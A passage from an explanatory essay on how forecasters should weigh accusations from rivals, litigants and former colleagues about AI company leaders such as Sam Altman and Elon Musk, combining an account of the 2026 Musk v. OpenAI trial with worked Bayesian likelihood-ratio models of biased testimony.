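# How much testimony from rivals, litigants and former colleagues should change risk estimates about AI leaders

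## What is the testimony about, and what does a forecaster want to estimate?

A handful of people run the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and outsiders have little first-hand knowledge of how honest those people are. The public relies largely on testimony, which here means any statement about what a leader did or is like, whether made under oath, to a reporter or in a memo. Much of this testimony comes from competitors, opponents in court, directors who lost their seats and colleagues who left. Most of them are interested witnesses, meaning they gain or lose something depending on whether others believe them.

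Forecasters who estimate the risks of AI have to decide how much testimony from rivals, litigants and former colleagues should change their estimates. The fullest record concerns Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Critics have made similar accusations against Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, and against the leaders of Anthropic, a rival company that former OpenAI staff started.

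### The people and the dates

Musk, Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman, the scientist Ilya Sutskever and seven others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk supplied much of the early money, though accounts of the amount range from $38 million to $44 million. In early 2018 he proposed to take control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit arm or by merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The other founders refused, and he left the board that February. Musk cited a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work, though journalists later pointed to the dispute over control.

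A second group left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Dario Amodei, who led research there, and his sister Daniela, a vice-president, started Anthropic with several colleagues. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, count seven former OpenAI leaders among its founders. The Amodeis are therefore both Altman's former colleagues and his competitors.

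On 17 November 2023 four members of OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. They complained about his candour, meaning whether he told directors and colleagues what they needed to know, without false statements or misleading omissions. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, Sutskever changed sides, and within five days Altman had his job back. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Most later testimony about Altman relates in some way to this episode.

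Musk sued in California state court in February 2024 and replaced that suit with a federal one in August. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission he had funded, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, of helping them. He had launched his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, alleging that Musk was trying to slow it down for his own benefit.

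The lawsuit produced a good deal of the public record. In October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever in a deposition, a sworn interview before trial, about the memo on Altman he had written for the board in 2023. In April 2026, shortly before the trial, *The New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast interview about the article, covers three areas of concern: possible fraud, safety work at OpenAI, and national security because of Altman's dealings in the Gulf.

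Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Over three weeks the jurors heard from Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley, Microsoft head Satya Nadella and Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's present board. Most of these witnesses, including those on Altman's side, had an interest in the outcome. Brockman valued his own stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Microsoft held 27 percent of the for-profit company. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board of OpenAI, which competes with xAI, though he had asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm.

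### Where the litigation stands

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine advisory jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted their finding the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the outcome a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that he would struggle there, because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had "a substantial amount of evidence" (Fortune, 2026).

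A week later, Musk's lawyers were preparing that appeal. They were also preparing for a possible second phase of the trial, on antitrust claims the jury had not heard, according to Swift (2026), *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. So the case may continue even at the trial court after the dismissal in May.

Two other disputes between the same companies are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through engineers it had hired away. Another federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI's July appeal concerns that dismissal, not the charity claims. xAI argued in its August brief that Lin had, among other errors, improperly discounted corroborating allegations from former xAI employees,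 according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). The second dispute is an antitrust suit in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. Musk's AI business, now part of his rocket company and trading as SpaceXAI, has settled with Apple but is still pursuing OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

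A forecaster should expect all this to produce more testimony, most of it from witnesses called by one side or the other to help it win.

### Four different claims

Press coverage of the trial tended to treat these men's honesty as one issue. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central fight as being over whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. That fairly describes the mood in the courtroom, but "trust" here covers at least four claims, and a person can believe some and reject the rest.

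The narrowest claim is that a leader told somebody something he knew to be untrue on a particular occasion. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to file a brief in support of Musk's suit, and one of them accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew of the agreements that barred departing employees from criticising the company for life. Documents can come close to settling such a claim, because they can show whether Altman had read or signed the agreements by the time he spoke.

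A broader claim is that the leader habitually misleads colleagues. Most of what the former insiders have said about Altman is of this kind. Sutskever confirmed at trial that his memo described a "consistent pattern of lying", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported, and Toner testified that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". Altman denied it and told the jury he believed he was honest and trustworthy. One proven falsehood is weak evidence of a habit, since most people who have managed others for twenty years have told a lie. The forecaster needs to know how often Altman misleads people compared with other chief executives, and a witness who has worked closely with two or three of them may not have a good sense of what is normal.

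Another claim is that a leader has broken the law or will break it. Musk is the main person making this claim about Altman, and he alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Directors and colleagues who complain of poor candour are not thereby alleging a crime or a civil wrong, since misleading a colleague is often legal. An executive can also break the law while telling everyone exactly what he is doing. Musk's lawyers also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a financial stake, including the fusion firm Helion and the chip maker Cerebras. Such a stake bears on candour if Altman kept it from people who needed to know, and on lawbreaking if he breached a legal duty in handling it.

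Whether Altman and Brockman breached a charitable trust is still an open question. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company in March 2025, she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust at all, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). She thought the early emails were "highly suggestive" but insufficient by themselves. Her view was provisional and based on a partial record, but if a forecaster takes it to mean that the chance a trust existed is about one half, the chance that anybody breached it can't be higher than that.

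Whether Musk has broken the law depends on whether a settlement counts, and whether a verdict under appeal does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued him in 2018 over a tweet about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each. In 2023, a jury in a shareholders' suit over the same tweet found him not liable. He has since lost a trial against investors who accused him of defrauding Twitter's shareholders. Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss* reported that he is appealing.

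The last claim is that a leader would attempt a power grab, meaning that a person or small group would try to gain illegitimate control over a company's AI, or use that AI to gain illegitimate control over a state. This claim matters most to people who worry about catastrophe, but the witnesses have said the least about it. The closest thing to it in Toner's testimony about Altman is his "resistance of board oversight", but many chief executives resist their boards without wanting power beyond the company.

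Most of the trial testimony about control concerned Musk. Altman recalled that the founders had asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk controlled it and then died, and that Musk had suggested control might pass to his children. Sutskever said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Both men were on the other side of that negotiation, and Altman was also a defendant in Musk's suit when he testified. Even if both accounts are completely accurate, Musk asked his co-founders for control, they refused, and he left. That is evidence of a desire for control, but not of an attempt to take it illegitimately.

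These claims are easy to confuse. After the *New Yorker* article appeared, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of OpenAI, urged his readers to study it. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asked whether they would want Altman to decide alone on releasing a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Most people would say no, even about an executive with a spotless reputation. Altman himself testified that the founders did not want artificial general intelligence, meaning AI better than humans, to be "under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. The case for outside review of such decisions doesn't depend much on the testimony about his character. An estimate of how likely he is to abuse his position depends partly on that testimony, but a power grab also takes opportunity and usually accomplices.

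For someone forecasting misconduct or a power grab, then, a particular falsehood and a habit of misleading people matter mainly as evidence about conduct that has not happened yet or has not come to light.

### From testimony to a probability

The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. A forecaster starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before counting that evidence. A reasonable prior usually begins with a base rate, which is how often something happens in a group of comparable people or cases. Forecasters can count many past cases of ordinary corporate misconduct, but nobody has a settled list of comparable cases for a power grab by the head of an AI company, so a prior for that claim is much less certain.

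The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster assigns a prior probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that some chief executive habitually misleads colleagues. A former colleague then makes the accusation. The forecaster judges that a colleague in that position would accuse a habitual misleader 60 percent of the time and an ordinarily honest executive 20 percent of the time, perhaps out of resentment or misunderstanding. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25 percent.

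Counting executives gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such executives, 100 are habitual misleaders, and 60 of them are accused. Of the other 900, 180 are also accused. That makes 240 accused executives, and 60 of them, or 25%, are habitual misleaders. The accusation multiplies the probability by 2.5, but the accused executive is still more likely than not to be innocent.

A likelihood ratio applies to a particular claim, so the same accusation can be strong evidence of habitual dishonesty but weak evidence that a leader would attempt a power grab. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 percent of ordinarily honest leaders would attempt a power grab if they had the chance, and 2 percent of habitual misleaders would. If there is a 10 percent chance that the leader is a habitual misleader, the overall probability of an attempt is 1.1 percent. If the accusation raises that 10 percent to 25 and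 affects the estimate in no other way, the probability of an attempt rises to 1.25 percent. A forecaster who thought misleaders were ten times as likely as honest leaders to attempt one would see a larger rise, from 1.9 percent to 3.25. In both cases, the result depends mostly on an assumption about how dishonesty relates to seizing power, which no witness in Oakland testified about.

### Two opposite errors

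A claim from a hostile source can still be evidence. OpenAI called Musk's allegations sour grapes and said that he wanted to help xAI. If that is entirely correct, his motive raises the chance that he would make the accusation even if it were false, which lowers the likelihood ratio. But the ratio falls to 1, where the evidence changes nothing, only if he would have been just as likely to make the accusation whatever Altman had done. That may be true of some of what Musk has said, but it has to be argued, and it can't be extended to Sutskever, who wrote his memo for OpenAI's own board months before Musk sued anybody.

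The opposite mistake is to count every hostile statement as new evidence. Likelihood ratios multiply only when each piece of evidence adds something that the earlier pieces did not contain. For example, Sutskever took his concerns about Altman to Toner, who described this as a starting point for the board's decision to fire him. Musk has since cited that decision to support his claim that he stopped funding OpenAI in response to deceptive conduct, which he says the board picked up on when it fired Altman. Musk's lawyers put the words of Sutskever, Toner and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, to Altman in cross-examination. Newspapers reported the exchange, and commentators wrote about the reports.

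A forecaster who hears five accounts from such a chain and gives each a likelihood ratio of 3 will multiply the odds by 243, which raises a 10 percent prior to 96 percent. If all five accounts rest on the same person or document, the ratio should be applied only once, which gives 25 percent. The real case lies somewhere in between, since Toner and McCauley had also dealt with Altman themselves as directors and did not rely on Sutskever to know how he behaved in board meetings.

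## How much is a statement worth when the speaker has a motive to make it?

A motive to accuse somebody lowers the likelihood ratio of the accusation, and a simple model shows by how much. The first case is a disinterested observer who has worked with a leader. If the leader has committed some kind of misconduct, the observer accuses him with probability 0.6. The probability isn't higher because some misconduct goes unnoticed and some people keep quiet. If the leader is innocent, the observer still accuses him with probability 0.05, through a mistake or misunderstanding. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.05, or 12.

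Suppose the speaker is a rival who half the time would accuse the leader whether or not the misconduct was real, and otherwise behaves like the observer. If the misconduct is real, the rival accuses with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8. If it isn't, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.525. The ratio falls to about 1.5.

An ally has the opposite bias. Suppose the ally praises the leader half the time whatever the facts, and otherwise behaves like the observer. The ally then accuses a guilty leader with probability 0.3 and an innocent one with probability 0.025. Loyalty halves both probabilities, so the ratio is still 12.

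| Speaker | Accuses if the misconduct is real | Accuses if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 10 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested observer | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 57 percent |
| Rival who accuses regardless half the time | 0.8 | 0.525 | 1.5 | 14 percent |
| Ally who praises regardless half the time | 0.3 | 0.025 | 12 | 57 percent |

The same calculation applies to testimony in a leader's favour. If every speaker either accuses or praises, the ally's praise lowers the probability of misconduct from 10 percent to only 7.4 percent, while praise from either the rival or the observer lowers it to 4.5 percent.

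### Statements against interest

An accusation by an ally is often a statement against interest, meaning one that could harm the speaker if others believe it. American courts usually exclude hearsay, but they have long had discretion to admit an out-of-court statement if the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to him that he was unlikely to make it unless he believed it. Federal courts look mainly for exposure to legal liability. California also counts hatred, ridicule and social disgrace, which are closer to what a colleague risks by criticising a popular chief executive.

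In the model above, the ally's accusation is worth only as much as a neutral observer's. Some political scientists think it can be worth more. Following an earlier model by Calvert, Myers (1998) argued in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a decision maker in a way a neutral adviser can't.

The disagreement is about how the bias works. The ally in the table ignores the evidence half the time and weighs it normally otherwise. Another ally might always look at the evidence but demand far more of it before accusing a friend. If that ally accuses a guilty leader with probability 0.2 and an innocent one with probability 0.005, the ratio is 40. Real allies probably do some of both, so using the neutral observer's ratio is cautious.

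Some evidence suggests that ordinary people discount statements that the speaker had a motive to make. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) studied newspaper endorsements in American presidential elections, using surveys from 2000 and 2004 that asked people which paper they read and how they planned to vote. Endorsements of the Democrat moved readers less when they came from a left-leaning paper than from a neutral or right-leaning one, and the reverse held for Republicans. The unsurprising endorsements shifted less than 1 percent of voter preference and the surprising ones up to 3 percent, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election study shows* (2008). This shows that readers discount predictable advice, but not whether they discount it by the right amount.

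A forecaster also has to identify the speaker's interest at the time he spoke. A colleague who has quietly fallen out with the leader or accepted a job elsewhere may still look like an ally to outsiders, but the forecaster should weigh his accusation as a rival's.

### Why a motive is not evidence of innocence

However strong the rival's motive, the accusation never becomes evidence that the leader is innocent, because the likelihood ratio approaches 1 without falling below it. If the rival would accuse regardless of the truth one time in ten, the ratio is 4.4. At one time in four it is 2.4, and at nine times in ten it is 1.06.

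A rival's accusation can still raise a risk estimate, though by less than a neutral observer's would. This is easy to miss when the motive comes to light late. A forecaster who mistook the rival for a neutral observer would have moved from 10 percent to 57 percent. On learning of the rivalry, he should lower his estimate to 14 percent. The drop only removes the excess weight he gave the accusation, so he shouldn't mistake it for evidence in the leader's favor.

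The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann made the same distinction in general terms. In their *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a source that answers at random does not change the listener's confidence. A report in favour of a claim lowers confidence in it only if the source is worse than random, meaning more likely to make the report when the claim is false than when it is true. Other philosophers treat an unreliable source as having a fixed bias, like a rival who would make the same accusation whether or not it was true. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that under either treatment the unreliable source supplies irrelevant information, which is no reason to believe the opposite of what the source reports.

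Some accusers may be more likely to accuse an honest leader than a guilty one. Guilty leaders might frighten or pay off the people who know most, so that accusations fall mainly on honest leaders. A competitor might save its attacks for the executive whom customers trust most. But anyone who claims this about an accuser needs evidence from the case beyond a motive.

### When the misconduct itself created the motive

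A rival's hostility often depends on whether the leader is guilty, though the discussion so far has treated the two as unrelated. A colleague who discovers that her boss has deceived her will be angry, and her anger gives her a motive to accuse him. His defenders can then cite that anger as a reason to disregard her, even though his deception caused it.

Suppose that a colleague begins with no grudge. If the leader deceives her, there is a 50 percent chance that she becomes angry enough to accuse him whether or not he is guilty. If he doesn't, there is a 5 percent chance that she becomes that angry for some other reason. When she is not angry, she behaves like the neutral observer. Overall, she accuses a guilty leader 80 percent of the time, as the rival does, but an innocent one only about 10 percent of the time. Her accusation is therefore 8.2 times as likely if the leader is guilty as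 if he is innocent, compared with 1.5 times for a rival who was hostile from the start.

If the forecaster can see for himself that the colleague is angry, her accusation adds no evidence, because we have assumed that an angry colleague would accuse the leader whether or not the leader deceived her. But her anger is ten times as likely if the leader deceived her as if the leader did not, so the anger itself gives a likelihood ratio of 10.

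Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, describe an extreme version of this. They imagine a measuring instrument that is unreliable exactly when the hypothesis it tests is true. A positive reading then proves the hypothesis, because if the hypothesis were false, the instrument would be reliable and would not have given a positive reading. In the same way, a person who becomes unfair only after someone wrongs her, and who is otherwise accurate, would never accuse an innocent man.

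The 5 percent is the weak point, because people also become furious over pay, credit, a blocked promotion or a lost argument about strategy, and honest leaders often cause that kind of anger. If an innocent leader would have made her equally angry 25 percent of the time, the ratio drops from 8.2 to 2.8. So the forecaster needs to know when the hostility began and what else had happened by then. Evidence that she trusted him until she found out about the alleged lie supports the higher ratio, while evidence of an earlier feud supports one close to the rival's 1.5.

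### Honesty, objectivity and the opportunity to observe

Speakers without a motive can also be wrong. David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, divided a witness's credibility into three parts. Veracity, or honesty, is whether the witness believes what she says. Objectivity is whether she based that belief on what she saw and heard rather than on what she expected or wanted. Opportunity to observe is how well placed she was and how well her senses worked. Secular Frontier's blog post *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016) applies the scheme to historical sources. It begins by distinguishing an event from somebody's testimony that it happened. We can be certain from the testimony alone that the event happened only if the witness is perfectly credible.

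Schum (1989), in *Knowledge, probability, and credibility*, treated assessing a witness as a cascaded inference, a chain of steps that can each fail. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* gives the example of a witness of imperfect credibility who places a defendant at the scene of a crime. A juror must first decide whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly his presence suggests guilt.

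An accusation of lying depends on more inferences than most testimony. Suppose a director reports that the chief executive lied to her about a safety review. If she believes her own report, formed that belief from the conversation, and heard him correctly, she has established only what he said. For it to be a lie, she must also be right that the statement was false and that he knew it. She can't observe what he knew, so even if she is completely credible about his words, she may be guessing about whether he lied.

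A motive can make a speaker less honest or less objective. Loss of objectivity is probably more common among colleagues, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. *Interpretive Blindness* (Asher and Hunter, 2021) describes a reporter who asks why a senator hasn't commented on a story about undisclosed gifts and is told that the senator has declared every gift he received. Someone who trusts the senator takes this as an answer, someone who doesn't takes it as an evasion, and both become more certain of their view. A colleague who already distrusts a leader will collect examples of evasion in the same way and report them sincerely. A colleague's sincerity therefore doesn't prove that her account is accurate, whether she distrusts the leader or is loyal and never noticed anything wrong.

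Lawyers and researchers have drawn up checklists for these weaknesses. The University of Texas' *Tests of testimonial credibility (Schum)* (1998), a lecture slide, lists "stakes, motives, interest" alongside expectancies, memory, conditions of observation and self-contradiction. Press coverage of AI leaders focuses mostly on motive, but a poor view can weaken testimony just as much. Suppose the neutral observer from the earlier example had only a 30 percent chance of being placed to see the misconduct if it occurred, and that when she wasn't, she accuses at the same 5 percent rate as when there was no misconduct. She then accuses a guilty leader with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.215, and her ratio falls from 12 to 4.3.

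That is almost the same as the 4.4 for a well-placed insider who would make the accusation one time in ten whether or not it was true. The comparison matters because the people who see most of a chief executive usually have most at stake in his success or failure, so a forecaster who listened only to disinterested people would hear mostly from those with little first-hand knowledge. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a similar trade-off, in which a leader can consult one adviser who shares his aims but knows less and another who knows more but is more biased. The leader sometimes does best to keep only the biased expert, but drops that expert when the bias grows large enough.

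People seem to consider both a witness's trustworthiness and the witness's access to information when they judge testimony. In *Can a Bayes’ Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues ran two studies with a model that treats these as separate inputs, and it fitted participants' ratings of guilt well.

### From the witness's report to the event

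Giulio D'Agostini, a physicist in Rome, worked out what happens to a piece of evidence when it reaches the listener only through a witness. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, separates the event from the report of it. His formula needs the chance that the event would happen if the claim is true, the chance that it would happen if the claim is false, and what he calls a lie factor. The lie factor is the probability that the witness reports the event when it did not happen, divided by the probability that she reports it when it did. It covers honest mistakes as well as lies. If g is the chance of the event when the claim is true, i the chance when it is false, and λ the lie factor, the formula simplifies to:

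likelihood ratio of the report = [g + λ(1 − g)] ÷ [i + λ(1 − i)]

With a perfect witness, λ is 0 and the ratio is g/i, as if the listener had seen the event. If λ is 1, the witness is just as likely to report the event when it didn't happen as when it did, and the ratio is 1.

D'Agostini's example uses two kinds of box. One contains only white balls, and the other contains one white ball and twelve black. Drawing a white ball from an unknown box favours the first kind by 13 to 1. Suppose instead that a collaborator looks at the ball, rolls a die, and misreports the colour whenever the die shows a six. The lie factor is then 1/5, and a report of "white" favours the first kind by only 3.82 to 1. The ratio falls by more than two thirds even though the collaborator tells the truth five times out of six.

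Suppose a leader told a director that a colleague had approved a decision when she hadn't, and that half of habitual misleaders would do this in a given year, compared with 2 percent of other executives. Seeing it happen would give a likelihood ratio of 25. A report from a fairly good witness, with a lie factor of 0.1, would give a ratio of 4.7. The same report from the rival in the table, whose lie factor is 0.525/0.8, or about 0.66, would give a ratio of 1.2.

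The ratio of a report can therefore never exceed 1/λ, however damning the event would be. For the rival, that ceiling is 1.5, whether he alleges something minor or something monstrous. D'Agostini suggests that a lie factor of 1/100 or 1/1,000 is very generous in many practical cases, so even an excellent witness should rarely multiply the odds by more than 100 or 1,000 on her word alone.

Lurid stories are particularly weak evidence. Suppose a witness with a lie factor of 1/100 alleges an act so extreme that no honest executive would commit it. If every habitual misleader would commit it, the report has a ratio of 100. If only one habitual misleader in a hundred would, the ratio is about 2, because a false report is nearly as likely as a true one even when the leader is a misleader. A more mundane allegation from the same witness could easily be worth more.

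### Partly reliable sources

D'Agostini's witness has a known error rate, but a forecaster often doesn't know what kind of source he is dealing with. Bovens and Hartmann handle this by assuming that the source is of one of two kinds. With probability r it is fully reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which makes the accusation with some fixed probability a whatever the truth is. When the source reports directly on the claim in question, the ratio is:

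1 + r ÷ [(1 − r) × a]

In the formula, how readily an unreliable source would accuse matters as much as how likely the source is to be unreliable. If r and a are both one half, the ratio is 3. If r stays at one half but the source always accuses when it is unreliable, as a committed enemy would, the ratio falls to 2. If it accuses only one time in ten when unreliable, the ratio rises to 11. So a muddled colleague who rarely accuses anyone can be a better witness than a sharp one with a vendetta.

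In this model, each report also changes how reliable the listener should think the source is. An accusation from the committed enemy raises the probability of misconduct from 10 percent to 18, and lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 50 percent to 9. The listener now thinks the accuser was very probably speaking out of enmity, but is still a little more inclined to believe the charge. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in a source that reports something unlikely, and their results supported Bovens and Hartmann's model.

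When a forecaster knows only that a source is better than random, Bovens and Hartmann propose averaging the updated probability over all possible levels of reliability. A single accusation then raises a prior of 10 percent to about 26 percent. One can object that this average ignores how the accusation itself should lower the listener's opinion of the source. Averaging the accusation rates before applying Bayes' rule accounts for this and gives 18 percent. Either way, an accusation from a source of unknown reliability deserves some weight, but it isn't enough to establish a claim on its own.

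### What checkable detail adds

The obvious way to learn whether a source is reliable is to test it on something already known. Bovens and Hartmann compare this to calibrating a technique for dating archaeological finds on objects with dates chiselled into them. In their model, a source has an even chance of being reliable and answers at random if it is not. If it correctly confirms two known facts, the probability that it is reliable rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the likelihood ratio of its accusation rises from 3 to 9.

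People are harder to calibrate than instruments, because a witness can describe the setting accurately and still give a false account of what happened. If a hostile colleague gets the date, the room and the people present right, this shows that she was there, but it shows little about her honesty or objectivity, since she would know those details even if she had invented the accusation.

The most useful details in an accusation are those that would probably fail to check out if it were false. Suppose a witness says that the leader denied knowing about a contract he had signed the week before. An investigator will find the signed contract nine times out of ten if the accusation is true, and perhaps three times out of ten if it is false. Finding the contract then multiplies the odds that the accusation is true by 3, while failing to find it divides them by 7. Confirming that a weekly meeting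 took place barely changes the odds, because it would have taken place anyway.

"He told me on Tuesday that the lawyers had approved it" is a better accusation than "he is a liar", even before anyone has checked, because it gives opponents something to refute, and a speaker who cares about her reputation takes a risk in saying it. Confidence carries a similar risk. Spellman's *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* reports two experiments with college students in which a mistake could damage a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. But the risk is real only if somebody is able and likely to check. A speaker risks little by inventing a precise account of a private conversation with no record and no third person present.

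Further statements from a source can't replace an outside check. Asher and Hunter show how a listener can come to trust a source more just by hearing more from it. Their listener starts 60 percent confident that a body of testimony is trustworthy, and treats each new instalment as more likely if the testimony is trustworthy. After three instalments he is 99 percent confident, and by the same arithmetic he could become that confident even if he heard the same content repeated.

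### What survives if the numbers are wrong

Nobody has measured how often rivals accuse innocent chief executives, so all these inputs are judgments, a point that critics of Bayesian methods in law have emphasized. Risinger (2013), in *Reservations about likelihood ratios (and some other aspects of forensic ‘Bayesianism’)*, stresses the limits of appeals to subjective probabilities. Dale (2022), in *On Rational Jurisprudence*, proves that Bayesian inputs can be found to justify almost any rule for reaching verdicts. The rule only has to acquit when there is no testimony and convict on some set of testimony. A juror could therefore justify convicting whenever two witnesses appear, whatever they say, even if required to start from even odds.

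Dale is right that Bayes' rule gives a reasonable conclusion only if the inputs are reasonable, and people will disagree about the inputs. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, note that forensic textbooks give a great deal of guidance on how experts should produce a likelihood ratio and very little on how recipients should use it. Readers who disagree with the 0.6 and 0.05 used here can substitute their own figures.

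D'Agostini advises varying doubtful inputs over a wide but believable range to see how the answer changes. Suppose the neutral observer's chance of accusing a guilty leader is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and her chance of accusing an innocent one is anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. Her likelihood ratio then ranges from 1.5 to 90, which moves a 10 percent prior to somewhere between 14 and 91 percent. For the rival who half the time accuses regardless of guilt, the same inputs give ratios from 1.1 to 1.9 and a result between 11 and 17 percent.

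We can therefore be much more certain that the rival's accusation has low value than that the observer's has high value, because a likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability that the speaker would have accused an innocent leader. If that probability is at least one half, the ratio is at most 2, however perceptive the speaker is otherwise. To give a hostile witness's accusation a ratio of 10, one must believe that she would have accused an innocent leader at most one time in ten.

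The ally's accusation is worth as much as the neutral observer's, whatever figure one chooses for loyalty. How much either is worth is very uncertain, because it depends on how rarely a fair-minded person makes a false accusation, and it is hard to tell whether that rate is 1 percent or 5 percent.

The one-half figure does not hold up, because the rival's ratio depends heavily on how often he would make the accusation whether or not it was true. A forecaster can look for evidence of this by checking whether he has attacked other competitors in the same terms, whether he made the charge before he had anything to gain, and whether he has ever conceded a point in the leader's favour.

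## How should accusations by rivals and opposing litigants be discounted?

A lawsuit shows outsiders more about a rival's motives than most disputes do, because each side has to tell the court what it wants. It also lets each side search the other's files.

### What Musk and OpenAI stood to gain

In January 2026 Musk sought between $79 billion and $134 billion for himself, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). An economist working for his side had estimated how much of OpenAI's value came from Musk's early contributions.

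On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed the remedies he was seeking. In *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) promised to seek nothing for himself and asked for the gains to go to OpenAI's charity. He also wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, take away their equity and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Under his proposal, the court would have kept authority over any later product release or fundraising that affected OpenAI's founding commitments.

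In a court reply three days later, OpenAI (2026) called this a "legal ambush" and part of a publicity campaign, noting that *The Wall Street Journal* had quoted Musk's lawyer on the change within minutes of the filing. OpenAI also said that Musk had until then sought only a payment to himself. That was nearly right, but Musk had also said in his January notice that he planned to seek an injunction, a line that OpenAI dismissed as boilerplate.

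Giving up the money only slightly reduced Musk's interest in the outcome. The court orders he still wanted would have hurt OpenAI, a competitor of his company xAI, and PBS reported that a win for him could derail OpenAI's plans to go public. The April notice lists xAI as a client of the lawyers who signed it. Musk also had an older grudge, since he and Altman had both wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive in its early years (Fortune, 2026).

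OpenAI had at least as much at stake. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) put the possible repayment to the charity at up to $150 billion. OpenAI's legal defence also gave it reasons to attack Musk. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, the defendants argued that he had sued too late and had himself done what he was complaining about. Evidence that Musk had once wanted a for-profit OpenAI under his own control helped with both arguments. A forecaster should therefore discount OpenAI's account of Musk in the same way as Musk's account of Altman.

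Some of what Musk and Altman say about each other has almost no value as evidence, because they would probably have insulted each other anyway. After Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, Musk wrote "Scam Altman strikes again", repeating a nickname he had used several times. Altman replied that Musk was selling investors on data centres in space, according to PYMNTS's *Musk and Altman Sling Scam Accusations Following Apple Lawsuit* (2026).

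Apple's accusation has different motives. Musk's company had sued Apple as well as OpenAI over the iPhone deal, so it is hard to see Apple as his ally. Apple would gain from a court finding that OpenAI took its secrets, but not from showing that Altman betrayed a charity. Apple's suit would bear on Altman's honesty only if it produced evidence that he knew of a theft or lied about one.

Musk's more specific charge, that his co-founders used his donations to build a business for themselves, deserves more weight than his insults. In a September 2017 email, later published by OpenAI (2024), he complained of "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". That was more than five years before the lawsuit and xAI, so neither can explain the complaint. But he was losing a negotiation over control at the time, which would have angered him even if his co-founders were honest.

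### What the lawsuit forced out

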